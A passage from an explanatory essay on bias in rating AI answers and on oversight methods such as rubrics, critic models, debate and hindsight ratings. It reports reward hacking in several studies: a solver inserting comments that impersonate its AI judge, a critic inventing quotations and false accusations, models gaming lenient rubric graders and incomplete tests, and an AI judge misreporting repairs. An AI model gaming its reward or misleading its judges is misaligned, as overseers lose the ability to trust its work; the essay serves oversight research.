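Correcting for formatting alone moved Claude 3 Opus further than correcting for length alone, even though length has the larger weight when the formula includes both. Longer answers tend to contain more lists, so when the formula leaves out length, the weight on lists captures some of its effect and rises from 0.031 to 0.111. The same overlap between features makes bias substitution possible in training.

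Newer leaderboards show similar effects. In Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), an answer 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival won 20 per cent of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67 per cent. Correcting for style moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first to fourth. Users also tended to prefer the answer that took longer to load, perhaps because they saw the wait as a sign of careful thought. Loading time is separate from the text, so Scale could have hidden it by showing neither answer until both were complete.

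Tone is harder to correct for. Arena's *Sentiment Control* added emoji and emotional tone to the formula, and the experimental Llama 4 model that Meta had tuned for conversation was among the models that fell. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64 per cent of the time. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54 per cent of the time, probably because some users ask a chatbot to make fun of them. In those cases, correcting for tone would penalise a model for doing what the user wanted.

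Arena has continued to adjust its formula. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that it stopped correcting its search leaderboard for style in August 2025, after noticing that style had different effects there. In May 2026 it added a term for voters' preference for the answer on the left, which showed up in votes collected during ordinary chats. If the site assigns sides at random, this correction removes no information about answer quality, because an answer's position is then unrelated to its quality.

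### When longer answers are better

Length is related to quality. LMSYS acknowledges that step-by-step reasoning may make an answer both longer and better, and that its correction for length can't separate the two effects. Suppose a developer trains a model to include a warning it used to omit, and its answers get longer and win more votes. If other models' longer answers also tend to win because they are more useful, the formula attributes much of the improvement to length, and the model's rank may hardly change.

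AlpacaEval, a test in which an AI judge compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline model, uses a related correction. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, fitted this formula to the judge's choices:

P(model beats baseline) = σ(s + c · tanh(d / SD) + t)

Here s is the model's strength relative to the baseline, d is the difference in length between the two answers, and SD is the standard deviation of that difference. The tanh function levels off, so making a very long answer even longer has little effect. The weight c is specific to each model, and t accounts for the difficulty of each instruction. Setting d to zero gives an estimate of how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

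Before the correction, telling GPT-4 Turbo to be concise or detailed moved its win rate between 22.9 and 64.3 per cent. Afterwards, the range was 41.9 to 51.6 per cent. The correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking and Chatbot Arena's rose from 0.94 to 0.98 (p = 0.07). But Arena's human voters also favoured longer answers, so the closer match suggests that the AI judge had favoured length even more than people do. It is weaker evidence that the corrected score is free of length bias.

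The correction also creates a loophole. A developer could cut off the answers to questions that a model handles badly, and the formula would treat the losses as an effect of brevity and adjust the score upward. Dubois and colleagues limited this by discouraging large values of c. Developers can still influence the score in other ways, such as changing the length a model aims for, which moved one model's corrected win rate between 23 and 29 per cent in *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024). *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that the method needs some answers of similar length to compare, and that AlpacaEval doesn't check whether it has them. If a model always writes twice as much as the baseline, its corrected score is an extrapolation.

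Correcting for style may be less necessary when raters are careful. *WorldPM* (2025) reports that controlling for style made little difference when predicting expert annotators' choices in the HelpSteer2 dataset, but a substantial difference when predicting Chatbot Arena votes and GPT-4's choices. The three datasets also contain different answers, so expertise may not fully explain the difference.

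All these corrections apply to votes already cast on answers from models that have finished training. The evidence from training is less encouraging. When Lamparth's team added a length penalty to the reward, the model wrote shorter answers but got more questions wrong.

### Rewriting answers in one style

Rewriting both answers in the same style before anyone rates them comes closer to real blinding. A Stanford study, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), recruited more than 100 researchers in language processing to write ideas and to review human and AI ideas without knowing their source. The team standardised the style of all the ideas before the review, according to The Decoder's *AI generated research ideas are more novel but there is a catch*. The reviewers still judged the AI's ideas more novel and slightly less feasible. If the rewriting worked, polished prose does not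 explain why the AI's ideas seemed more novel.

A rewriter can also change the content. In *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026), two annotators compared 320 research ideas with AI rewrites in other styles and judged that 93.1 per cent of the rewrites kept the scientific substance. At that rate, about 13 per cent of comparisons between two rewritten answers would include at least one whose substance had changed.

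Priest (2026), in *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, ran a more thorough test, though AI systems made the decisions instead of people. Priest had AI models rewrite complaints about US financial companies, each in 36 styles that suggested writers of different ages, education, social class and location. An AI system then decided whether the customer should get money, some other remedy or nothing. For 500 of the complaints, Priest had GPT-4o-mini rewrite all 36 versions in plain, polite, chronological prose, then had the decisions made again.

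When GPT-4o-mini made the decisions, this second rewriting reduced the gap between more and less educated styles by 94 per cent and the gap between higher- and lower-status styles by 87 per cent. The system's response to real changes in the facts stayed at 96 to 102 per cent of its earlier strength. However, the gaps were small to begin with, at most half a percentage point in the share of complaints that received money. When a different system made the decisions, two of the gaps reversed direction.

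The rewriting also did not make decisions about individual complaints more stable, so in this case it mostly removed a bias and left the noise. Two AI auditors disagreed about how often the rewrites had materially changed the facts, with one flagging 3.3 per cent of them and the other 11.7 per cent.

Some biases survive rewriting. AI judges tend to favour their own answers, and *Beyond the Surface* (2025) found that putting both answers into the same style reduced this preference but did not eliminate it. Rewriting also doesn't remove invented sources or agreement with a mistaken user. Hedges are especially difficult to handle, because deleting "I'm not sure" changes what the answer claims, while keeping it leaves a cue that can influence the rater. Priest told the rewriter to preserve the certainty of every claim, which is the safer choice.

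These tests all used fixed texts. In training, the reward model would have to score rewritten answers, because it would have learned from ratings of rewritten answers. Training would then do little to reward the language model for writing clearly, since the rewriter would fix unclear answers before they were scored. The language model might also learn to produce whatever text the rewriter turns into an impressive answer.

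### Hidden duplicates and planted errors

A developer can mix test items into the raters' queue under any protocol. The simplest ones check whether raters are paying attention. *Reducing Authorship Attribution Risk in Student Texts Through Style-Conditioned Rewriting* (2026) describes a comparison of writing styles in which each participant rated 30 items plus three attention checks, and anyone who failed a check was excluded. If each check has three possible answers, someone clicking at random will pass all three about once in 27 attempts.

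Hidden duplicates measure reliability, as they did for Hodgson's wine judges. The developer shows a rater the same pair of answers twice, some time apart, and swaps their positions to expose anyone who simply favours the left-hand side. Suppose that on each occasion the rater departs from their usual choice with probability e. The two choices will match with probability

(1 − e)² + e²

A rater who repeats 82 per cent of choices therefore has an e of about 0.1. This assumes that every pair is equally difficult and that the rater doesn't remember the first choice.

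Developers can measure raters' accuracy with planted errors. They change a fact or a reasoning step in a correct answer and see whether the rater accepts it. If a rater accepts 10 of 40 altered answers, the estimated false positive rate is 25 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 14 to 40 per cent. Ranking individual raters takes many planted errors, but pooling results across raters gives a good estimate for the whole group. The queue must also include unaltered answers, or a rater who rejects everything will get a perfect score. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji gave deliberately flawed, machine-written answers to crowdworkers, experts and AI judges, and reported a bias in the ratings of answers with factual errors.

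The result depends on which errors the developer plants. Wen's experiments suggest that optimising a model against a poor reward can leave it with mistakes that raters tend to miss, so errors planted at the start of training could overstate how well raters catch the model's mistakes by the end. A fairer test would use the current model's own wrong answers to questions with known solutions.

Agreement between raters is a much worse guide, because a shared bias increases it. Suppose two answers are equally good and each rater independently picks the longer one with probability p. Two raters will agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 50 per cent if they have no bias (p = 0.5), 58 per cent if p is 0.7, and 82 per cent if p is 0.9. The rater in the earlier example also had a repeat rate of 82 per cent, so neither agreement nor hidden duplicates can distinguish a good judge who errs one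 time in ten from someone who picks the longer answer nine times in ten.

Quality checks based on agreement can make a shared bias worse. If most raters favour longer answers, a company that drops raters who often disagree with the majority will lose the people who resisted the bias. In September 2025 Arena began removing votes from users with statistically anomalous voting patterns. That should reduce noise from people who vote arbitrarily, but it doesn't protect against a cue that sways nearly everyone.

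To expose a shared bias, the developer has to plant pairs that differ only in the cue. *Judging the Judges* (2026) did this for layout, presenting the same content as plain prose and with formatting such as headings and lists. On 30 pairs, two human annotators preferred the formatted version 57 per cent of the time on average, while four of the five AI judges preferred it 73 to 97 per cent of the time. Sixty human judgements are too few to distinguish 57 per cent from an even split, but the results suggest that people are less easily swayed by formatting than most of these AI judges.

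These checks used fixed items. To test whether the checks produce better models, a developer could train one model on all raters' labels and another only on labels from raters who passed, then compare the two models' answers using an independent measure of quality.

### Breaking a judgement into a rubric

Hosking's crowdworkers let their overall impression of an answer affect their judgement of its facts. Rubrics are meant to prevent this by replacing one broad question with many specific ones, such as whether an answer names the main side effect of a drug. HealthBench, a medical benchmark from 2025, is a large example. Each of its 5,000 conversations has a rubric, written by physicians, that covers such things as factual accuracy, safety and communication (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026, *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*).

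Developers now use rubrics as training rewards as well. An AI grader marks each criterion as met or not, and the reward is

R = Σ wₖgₖ / Σ wₖ

where wₖ is the weight of criterion k, and gₖ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if it doesn't. An answer that meets criteria worth 7 of the 10 available points has a reward of 0.7.

Specific questions do not automatically remove irrelevant cues, because a rubric can include needless requirements about style. *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) tested rubrics on fixed pairs of answers, each with a short, better answer and a worse one. When the worse answer was longer or more heavily formatted, judgments based on the rubrics were generally less accurate. Comparing candidate criteria against alternative answers helped discourage needless criteria.

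### Models that satisfied the rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on medical and science questions, with its answers scored against rubrics. They found two ways the reward could rise without a matching improvement. The grader was GPT-4o-mini in some runs and the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B in others. A panel of three stronger AI models, which played no part in the training, also graded the answers.

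The first problem was a lenient grader. Before training, GPT-4o-mini wrongly gave credit on 10.3 per cent of all the medical criteria it checked, as judged by a majority of the panel. During training, the researchers looked at the criteria on which the model being trained had gained credit since the last check. All three panel members rejected 39 per cent of these new credits early in the medical run and 65 per cent by the end. With the stronger grader, the share stayed between 15 and 21 per cent. Training made answers that exploited the weak grader's errors more common, just as it does with answers that exploit a rater's bias.

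Many of the errors were simple. The grader accepted an answer that met only one part of a two-part criterion, assumed the answer included a point it never stated, or gave credit for mentioning the right topic without making the required claim. Both graders made these kinds of errors in similar proportions, but the weaker one made about seven times as many.

The second problem was the rubric itself. In the medical run with the stronger grader, the three panel models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8 per cent of questions when they used the rubric. When they compared answers without it, they preferred the original model's on 78.4 per cent. Without the rubric, their ratings on a seven-point scale changed as follows:

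| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

The trained model wrote much longer answers with more claims, including more false ones. In a sample of the rubrics, 90.2 per cent of the weight rewarded an answer for including something, and only 8.6 per cent depended on whether it was correct or left something out. Training raised the share of inclusion criteria the model met from 27.6 to 42.5 per cent, which is worth about 13 points of reward out of 100. The original model met 51.6 per cent of the correctness and omission criteria, so failing all of them after training would have lowered its reward by only about 4 points.

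The judges in these comparisons were also AI models and may share blind spots. But AI judges usually favor long answers, so length bias can't explain why they preferred the original model's shorter ones. A bigger limitation is that the researchers ran each training condition only once. They also did not test whether changing the weights would have prevented the decline.

HealthBench scores only partly revealed the problem. With the weak grader, the model's score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the stronger grader, the score kept rising, even though the rubric-free judges preferred the original model. HealthBench also bases about three-quarters of its weight on including content, so a model trained to include more should do well on it.

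Researchers have proposed several repairs. *RubricArmor* (2026) looks for defects in a rubric and corrects them before training. *MetaRubric* (2026) revises the criteria during training in response to the model's errors. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random part of the rubric at each step, so that the model never trains on exactly the same one twice. It also has a second, stronger AI judge check for exploitation every 20 steps. Random omission makes any single criterion harder to exploit, but if the full rubric mostly rewards inclusion, so will a random part of it. Writing the missing penalties is difficult because a physician can list what a good answer should mention far more easily than all the ways an answer could mislead. Comparing the trained model with the original model, without using the rubric, requires no such list, and this comparison exposed the problem in Mahmoud's experiment.

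## Protocols that help the rater check

Hiding a model's name or correcting for length doesn't help a rater who can't find the bug in a program. The raters in Wen's experiments accepted many wrong answers because they had too little time to check them. Researchers have tried giving raters an AI helper, delaying the rating until the consequences of an answer are known, and replacing raters' opinions with a test a computer can run.

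### Critiques written by a model

The simplest aid is a model that reads an answer and lists its problems. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to criticise summaries of short texts. People who saw the critiques found about 50 per cent more flaws. In summaries written to mislead, they found the intended flaw 50 per cent more often. But the models were better at telling good answers from bad ones than at explaining what was wrong, so a model may fail to mention a flaw it can detect. Larger models did not clearly close this gap.

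*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to computer code with CriticGPT, a GPT-4 model trained by RLHF to write critiques. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and described each one, then rated several critiques of the altered code. Because they knew where the bug was, they could more easily tell a useful critique from one that only sounded expert. CriticGPT caught substantially more inserted bugs than human reviewers, who had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each answer. On code with naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred its critiques to human ones 63 per cent of the time.

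CriticGPT also invented bugs and complained about trivia much more often than people did. Reviewers who edited its drafts raised fewer false problems than CriticGPT alone, but more than reviewers without help. The researchers could adjust the balance by generating 28 critiques and choosing the one with the highest value of

reward model's score + m × number of problems listed

Raising m increases the number of both real and imaginary bugs reported. McAleese and colleagues did not know which value of m would produce the best training data.

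A simple model shows why both numbers matter. Suppose that an unaided rater accepts a share a of answers, whether they are right or wrong. A critic points out a real flaw in a wrong answer with probability c and invents one in a right answer with probability f. The rater believes a true criticism with probability t and a false one with probability u, and rejects the answer if so. Right answers are then more likely than wrong ones to be accepted by

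a × (c·t − f·u)

If a is 0.9, c is 0.7, f is 0.2, and the rater believes 80 per cent of all criticisms, the difference is 0.36. A critic that finds every bug but also invents one in every correct answer is useless to a rater who can't tell the real bugs from the invented ones.

OpenAI also tried its critic on answers from ChatGPT's training data that a first rater had called flawless. When the critic flagged a problem, a second rater who saw the critique agreed 24 per cent of the time that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second raters marked down 6 per cent of "flawless" answers to a similar degree. This comparison favours the critic, because the 24 per cent covers only answers it had flagged. There was also no independent record of which problems were real, so a persuasive critique of a good answer would have counted as a success.

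Planted errors avoid that difficulty. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, put 100 errors into ten psychology papers and gave the papers to leading AI models and two commercial reviewing tools. The best system found 71 errors and the worst found 30. Together, the systems found 93, and the seven they all missed were places where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. These results are much better than those of the *BMJ*'s reviewers, although the papers and errors were different. But Litvak did not count the false problems the systems reported, and combining reports from several systems means including the mistakes each one makes.

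### How much of the AI's work to show

A rater can also use an AI to find evidence without seeing its conclusion. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) compared ways to help people check the accuracy of sentences written by Google's Gemini. An AI fact-checker with a search engine judged 87.7 per cent of 1,918 sentences correctly, while individual human raters were right on 75.1 per cent. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, it was right only 60.5 per cent of the time, compared with 71.3 per cent for a majority vote of human raters. Sending just those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3 per cent.

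The researchers then gave new groups of raters different parts of the AI's report. Search results and quotations from web pages raised individual accuracy on the 280 sentences from 69.3 to 73.3 per cent. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict helped raters more when the AI was right but made them less accurate than unaided raters when it was wrong, the same automation bias that radiologists showed with mammograms. The two effects largely cancelled out.

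With quotations to help the human raters, the combined system reached 91.3 per cent, up from 89.3 per cent. Some of this improvement may have come from practice, because raters from earlier rounds could take part again. In a later round, unaided individuals scored 82.7 per cent on the full set, and the combined system reached 90.3 per cent without any help for the raters. By then the quotations no longer made a significant difference, and the AI's full report with its confidence score made raters less accurate. A developer would therefore need to keep testing whether help benefits its raters.

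Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave people much more time. They paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 difficult questions about law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, the freelancers saw GPT-4's answer and then did about 20 minutes of online research. Half of them also received a list of points to check, written by GPT-4. Freelancers with the list chose the right answer 73 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent for those without it. Accepting all of GPT-4's answers would have scored 75 per cent. Doing the research also made the freelancers more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones.

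Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, reported a more hopeful result, in which people chatting with an unreliable model did better than either the people or the model alone. Recchia's team reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, people did worse if the conversation went beyond one exchange. They suggest that many participants relied on their own knowledge when they knew the answer and otherwise trusted the model. The longer conversations may also have been about harder questions. But if Recchia's explanation is right, the advantage of working with the model will disappear as models come to know everything their raters know.

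### Debate before a judge

A single helper can mislead a rater without anyone objecting. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a remedy. Two AI models argue for different answers, and a person or a weaker model judges which is right. They hoped that refuting a lie would be easier than telling one convincingly.

Debate has worked most clearly on tasks where the debaters have information that the judge lacks. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), the debaters could read a text that the judge could not, and making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate. This makes sense if the text contains a sentence that settles the question, because the honest debater can quote it and the judge can understand it. A judge who can already see everything gains less. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs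 judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested AI judges on a wider range of tasks, including mathematics and coding. Debate beat "consultancy", in which one adviser argues for an answer assigned at random, but when the debaters had no extra information, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

Consultancy is an easy protocol to beat, because the adviser argues for the wrong answer half the time and nobody argues back. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) criticises comparisons with consultancy for measuring the judge's accuracy rather than how much a protocol rewards telling the truth, which is what matters for training.

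Two newer trials with human judges compared debate with consultancy. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman and colleagues, 2025) asked people about COVID-19. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used claims about unfamiliar science and technology, such as whether supersonic airliners ever flew commercially. In the second trial, each judge chose between two statements, read a debate with three short turns per side, and then chose again.

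| Trial | Protocol | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues | One adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | One adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate, then a group vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |

The 16-point gain in the second trial is weaker evidence for debate than it looks. The judges began below 50 per cent, so random guessing after the debate would also have raised their average. The percentages imply 92 judges, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval for their final accuracy of about 47 to 68 per cent, a range that includes 50. The final difference of about nine points between debate and a single adviser could also easily be due to chance. Rahman's trial is better evidence because its judges began above 50 per cent and the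 final difference of ten points was statistically significant.

Voting gave better results than individual judgement in Carro's trial, and weighting the votes by confidence raised accuracy to 65.3 per cent. Discussing the debate as a group did not help. Debate had a less predictable effect on AI judges. Without planted beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent after reading debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, though the fall was not quite statistically significant.

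The critic's ability also matters. Carro and colleagues report that *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Otherwise the critic adds little except more text to read.

### Training with an opponent

A protocol that works on fixed answers may fail once a model is trained against it. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this on mathematics problems in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). They trained one model both to solve problems and to criticise solutions. A weaker AI judge voted eight times on whether each solution was correct. The solver's reward was the share of votes that called the solution correct, and the critic's was the share that called it incorrect. The researchers used the true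 answers only to measure progress.

Without a critic, the solver learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge. By 60 per cent of the way through training, it did so in almost every solution. Its reward rose while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge remained reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent instead of 72.6, then held steady. Rewarding correct answers directly gave 77.3 per cent. The stability matters more than the two extra points, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

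The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs, it won nearly every debate by writing very long critiques, until the researchers limited them to between 50 and 150 words. Even then, it quibbled over the wording of problems. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the question. Giving the solver a chance to reply made the weakened judge more reliable, although the solver partly used it to make accusations in capital letters. Kenton and colleagues think that debaters will learn to exploit the judge by default unless developers restrict them. Their judge was an AI, and the answers were numbers that either matched or didn't, so human judges of essays or advice might respond differently.

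### Judging an answer by its consequences

In debate, a judge predicts whether advice is good. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, which lets the rater find out what happens when someone follows the advice.

Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution. One with 8K is worth 1 to the customer, and one without it is worth −1. If the customer thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a television has 8K, buying it looks worth 0. A chatbot that falsely promises 8K might raise that estimate to 95 per cent, making the purchase look worth 0.95 − 0.05, or 0.9. A customer who rates the chatbot before the television arrives rewards the false promise. If the customer rates the chatbot after the television arrives without 8K, the purchase is worth −1 and the promise no longer earns a good rating.

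Real customers would take too long to report back, so the researchers had a larger language model play the customer and simulate the outcome, which did not depend on what the chatbot had claimed. They trained one chatbot on ratings given right after the conversation and another on ratings given after the outcome, then tested both with 200 people.

| Chatbot trained on | Rating straight away (1 to 5) | Rating after the outcome | Value to the customer (−1 to 1) | Regret |
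|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Ratings in hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

People liked the two chatbots about equally at first, so an ordinary satisfaction survey would have missed a large difference in how useful they were. But the training used simulated ratings, so the experiment doesn't show how real people's delayed ratings would have changed the model.

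Shopping also suits the method unusually well. The researchers had a table of every product's true features, and a missing feature becomes obvious as soon as the product arrives. For medical or career advice, a simulator would have to predict the outcome. Liang and colleagues point out that a chatbot can't influence the simulator's errors by misdescribing a product, but it could still gain by recommending whatever the simulator overrates. Waiting for real outcomes would avoid this problem, but the feedback would be slow and noisy, and bad advice could harm the people who follow it. Some consequences also stay hidden. In the human test, people who bought nothing received no further information, so their later ratings couldn't penalise a chatbot for talking them out of a good purchase.

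### Tests, proofs and measurements

Checking an answer doesn't always require a human opinion. A program can compare the answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, run code against a set of tests, or verify each step of a formal proof, and developers can use the result directly as a reward. A confident tone doesn't affect the result. But such programs can't test whether advice is tactful, and a valid proof is useless if someone has stated the wrong theorem.

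An incomplete test also rewards wrong programs that pass it, and this does the most damage on problems the model can't yet solve. Ideal training doesn't change the relative frequency of two answers with the same reward, however strong the optimisation pressure. Suppose a model solves a coding problem properly in 20 per cent of attempts and writes a wrong program that passes the tests in 2 per cent. Under strong pressure, about 9 per cent of its programs will be wrong ones that pass. If it solves a harder problem in only 0.1 per cent of attempts and still writes a wrong program that passes in 2 per cent, the share will be about 95 per cent.

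*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) tested small models on tasks where the researchers could calculate the true reward exactly. In every replication run, training with a checker that was too lenient produced a lower true reward than training on the exact reward, and the difference was statistically significant in most of them. In *Gaia2* (2026), an agent training on search tasks began to fill its answers with increasingly complex code, which led the AI part of the checker to accept wrong answers. Adding a style check stopped this.

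A correct result can also hide a failure to learn the intended skill. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) gives the example of a model that finds a number by bisection, repeatedly halving the range of possible values, when the problem was meant to test mathematical analysis. This may not matter to an engineer who only needs the number, but the score is misleading for a researcher who wants to know whether the model can do the analysis.

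Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, recommends that developers look for such gaps before training begins by feeding the checker deliberately wrong answers to see which ones it accepts. Repairing a gap is harder. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, had AI models write new tests to block wrong programs that had passed the old ones, but 61.9 per cent of the new tests rejected the correct program. An AI judge then decided whether each test would work. Running the code for 61 tests that it approved showed that it was wrong about 30. The judge reported seven coding tasks as repaired, but only one was. Running each new test on both a correct program and a wrong one would have caught these mistakes.

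### Helpers that learn to persuade

The strongest objection to AI helpers is that they may learn to persuade raters instead of informing them. CriticGPT's reward came from people's ratings of its critiques. Suppose that, in the earlier example, further training leads the critic to invent a problem in half of all correct answers and makes raters believe 90 per cent of its criticisms. Raters would then reject more wrong answers, but also many more right ones, and the difference in acceptance between the two would fall from 0.36 to 0.16. A developer who counted only the bugs found would think the critic had improved.

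People are not good at noticing when an adviser is unreliable. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer tricky questions about topics such as physics and probability, then discuss some of them with an AI that argued for an assigned answer. Participants who learned the correct answer after each conversation came to follow a consistently right AI 67 per cent of the time and a consistently wrong one 21 per cent. Without that feedback, participants followed the wrong AI 48 per cent of the time and the right one 38 per cent. Arguing for the correct answer gave the AI an advantage only when people were already very confident in their own answers.

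The researchers chose questions that people found difficult and told participants not to look anything up, so raters with a search engine might do better. But raters of chatbot answers seldom learn whether they were right, so the condition without feedback is more relevant.

Much of AI's persuasive power seems to come from the amount of information it provides. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that an unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and that restricting it to about 12 reduced its persuasiveness to human levels. Information can also persuade people of the truth. In *Just the Facts* (2026), conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 12 points even when the AI was not told to persuade, and the effect was much weaker when it could not use facts. Roughly halving the length of its replies made no detectable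 difference, so a helper can be brief and still change someone's mind with evidence.

Accuracy can suffer when developers aim for persuasion. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would shift political opinions by 15.9 percentage points, compared with 9.4 for the average condition. The most persuasive conditions also produced substantial amounts of inaccurate information. Telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive, which suggests that the false claims were a by-product of making so many claims. The model made an average of 22 claims in those conditions, too many for a rater to check in a few minutes, so the false claims may persuade the rater as well as the true ones do.

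These results support short critiques with a few specific claims and quotations that the rater can look up. They also support rewarding a critic for finding planted errors and penalising it for complaining about answers known to be correct, since neither score depends on whether a rater found the critique convincing. Kenton's team tried a related approach, using true labels to reward a critic for leading the judge to the right verdict. The critic learned slowly, although the same model quickly learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones when rewarded for that alone. It may therefore be easier to make a critic honest than to train it to help a judge reach the right verdict.

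The most direct test would be to train one model on ratings from people with AI help and another on ratings from people without it, then compare the two models' answers using an independent measure of quality. McAleese and colleagues called this the ideal evaluation but found it too expensive. They assumed that catching more bugs would lead to a better model, but warned that AI critics could introduce consistent new biases.
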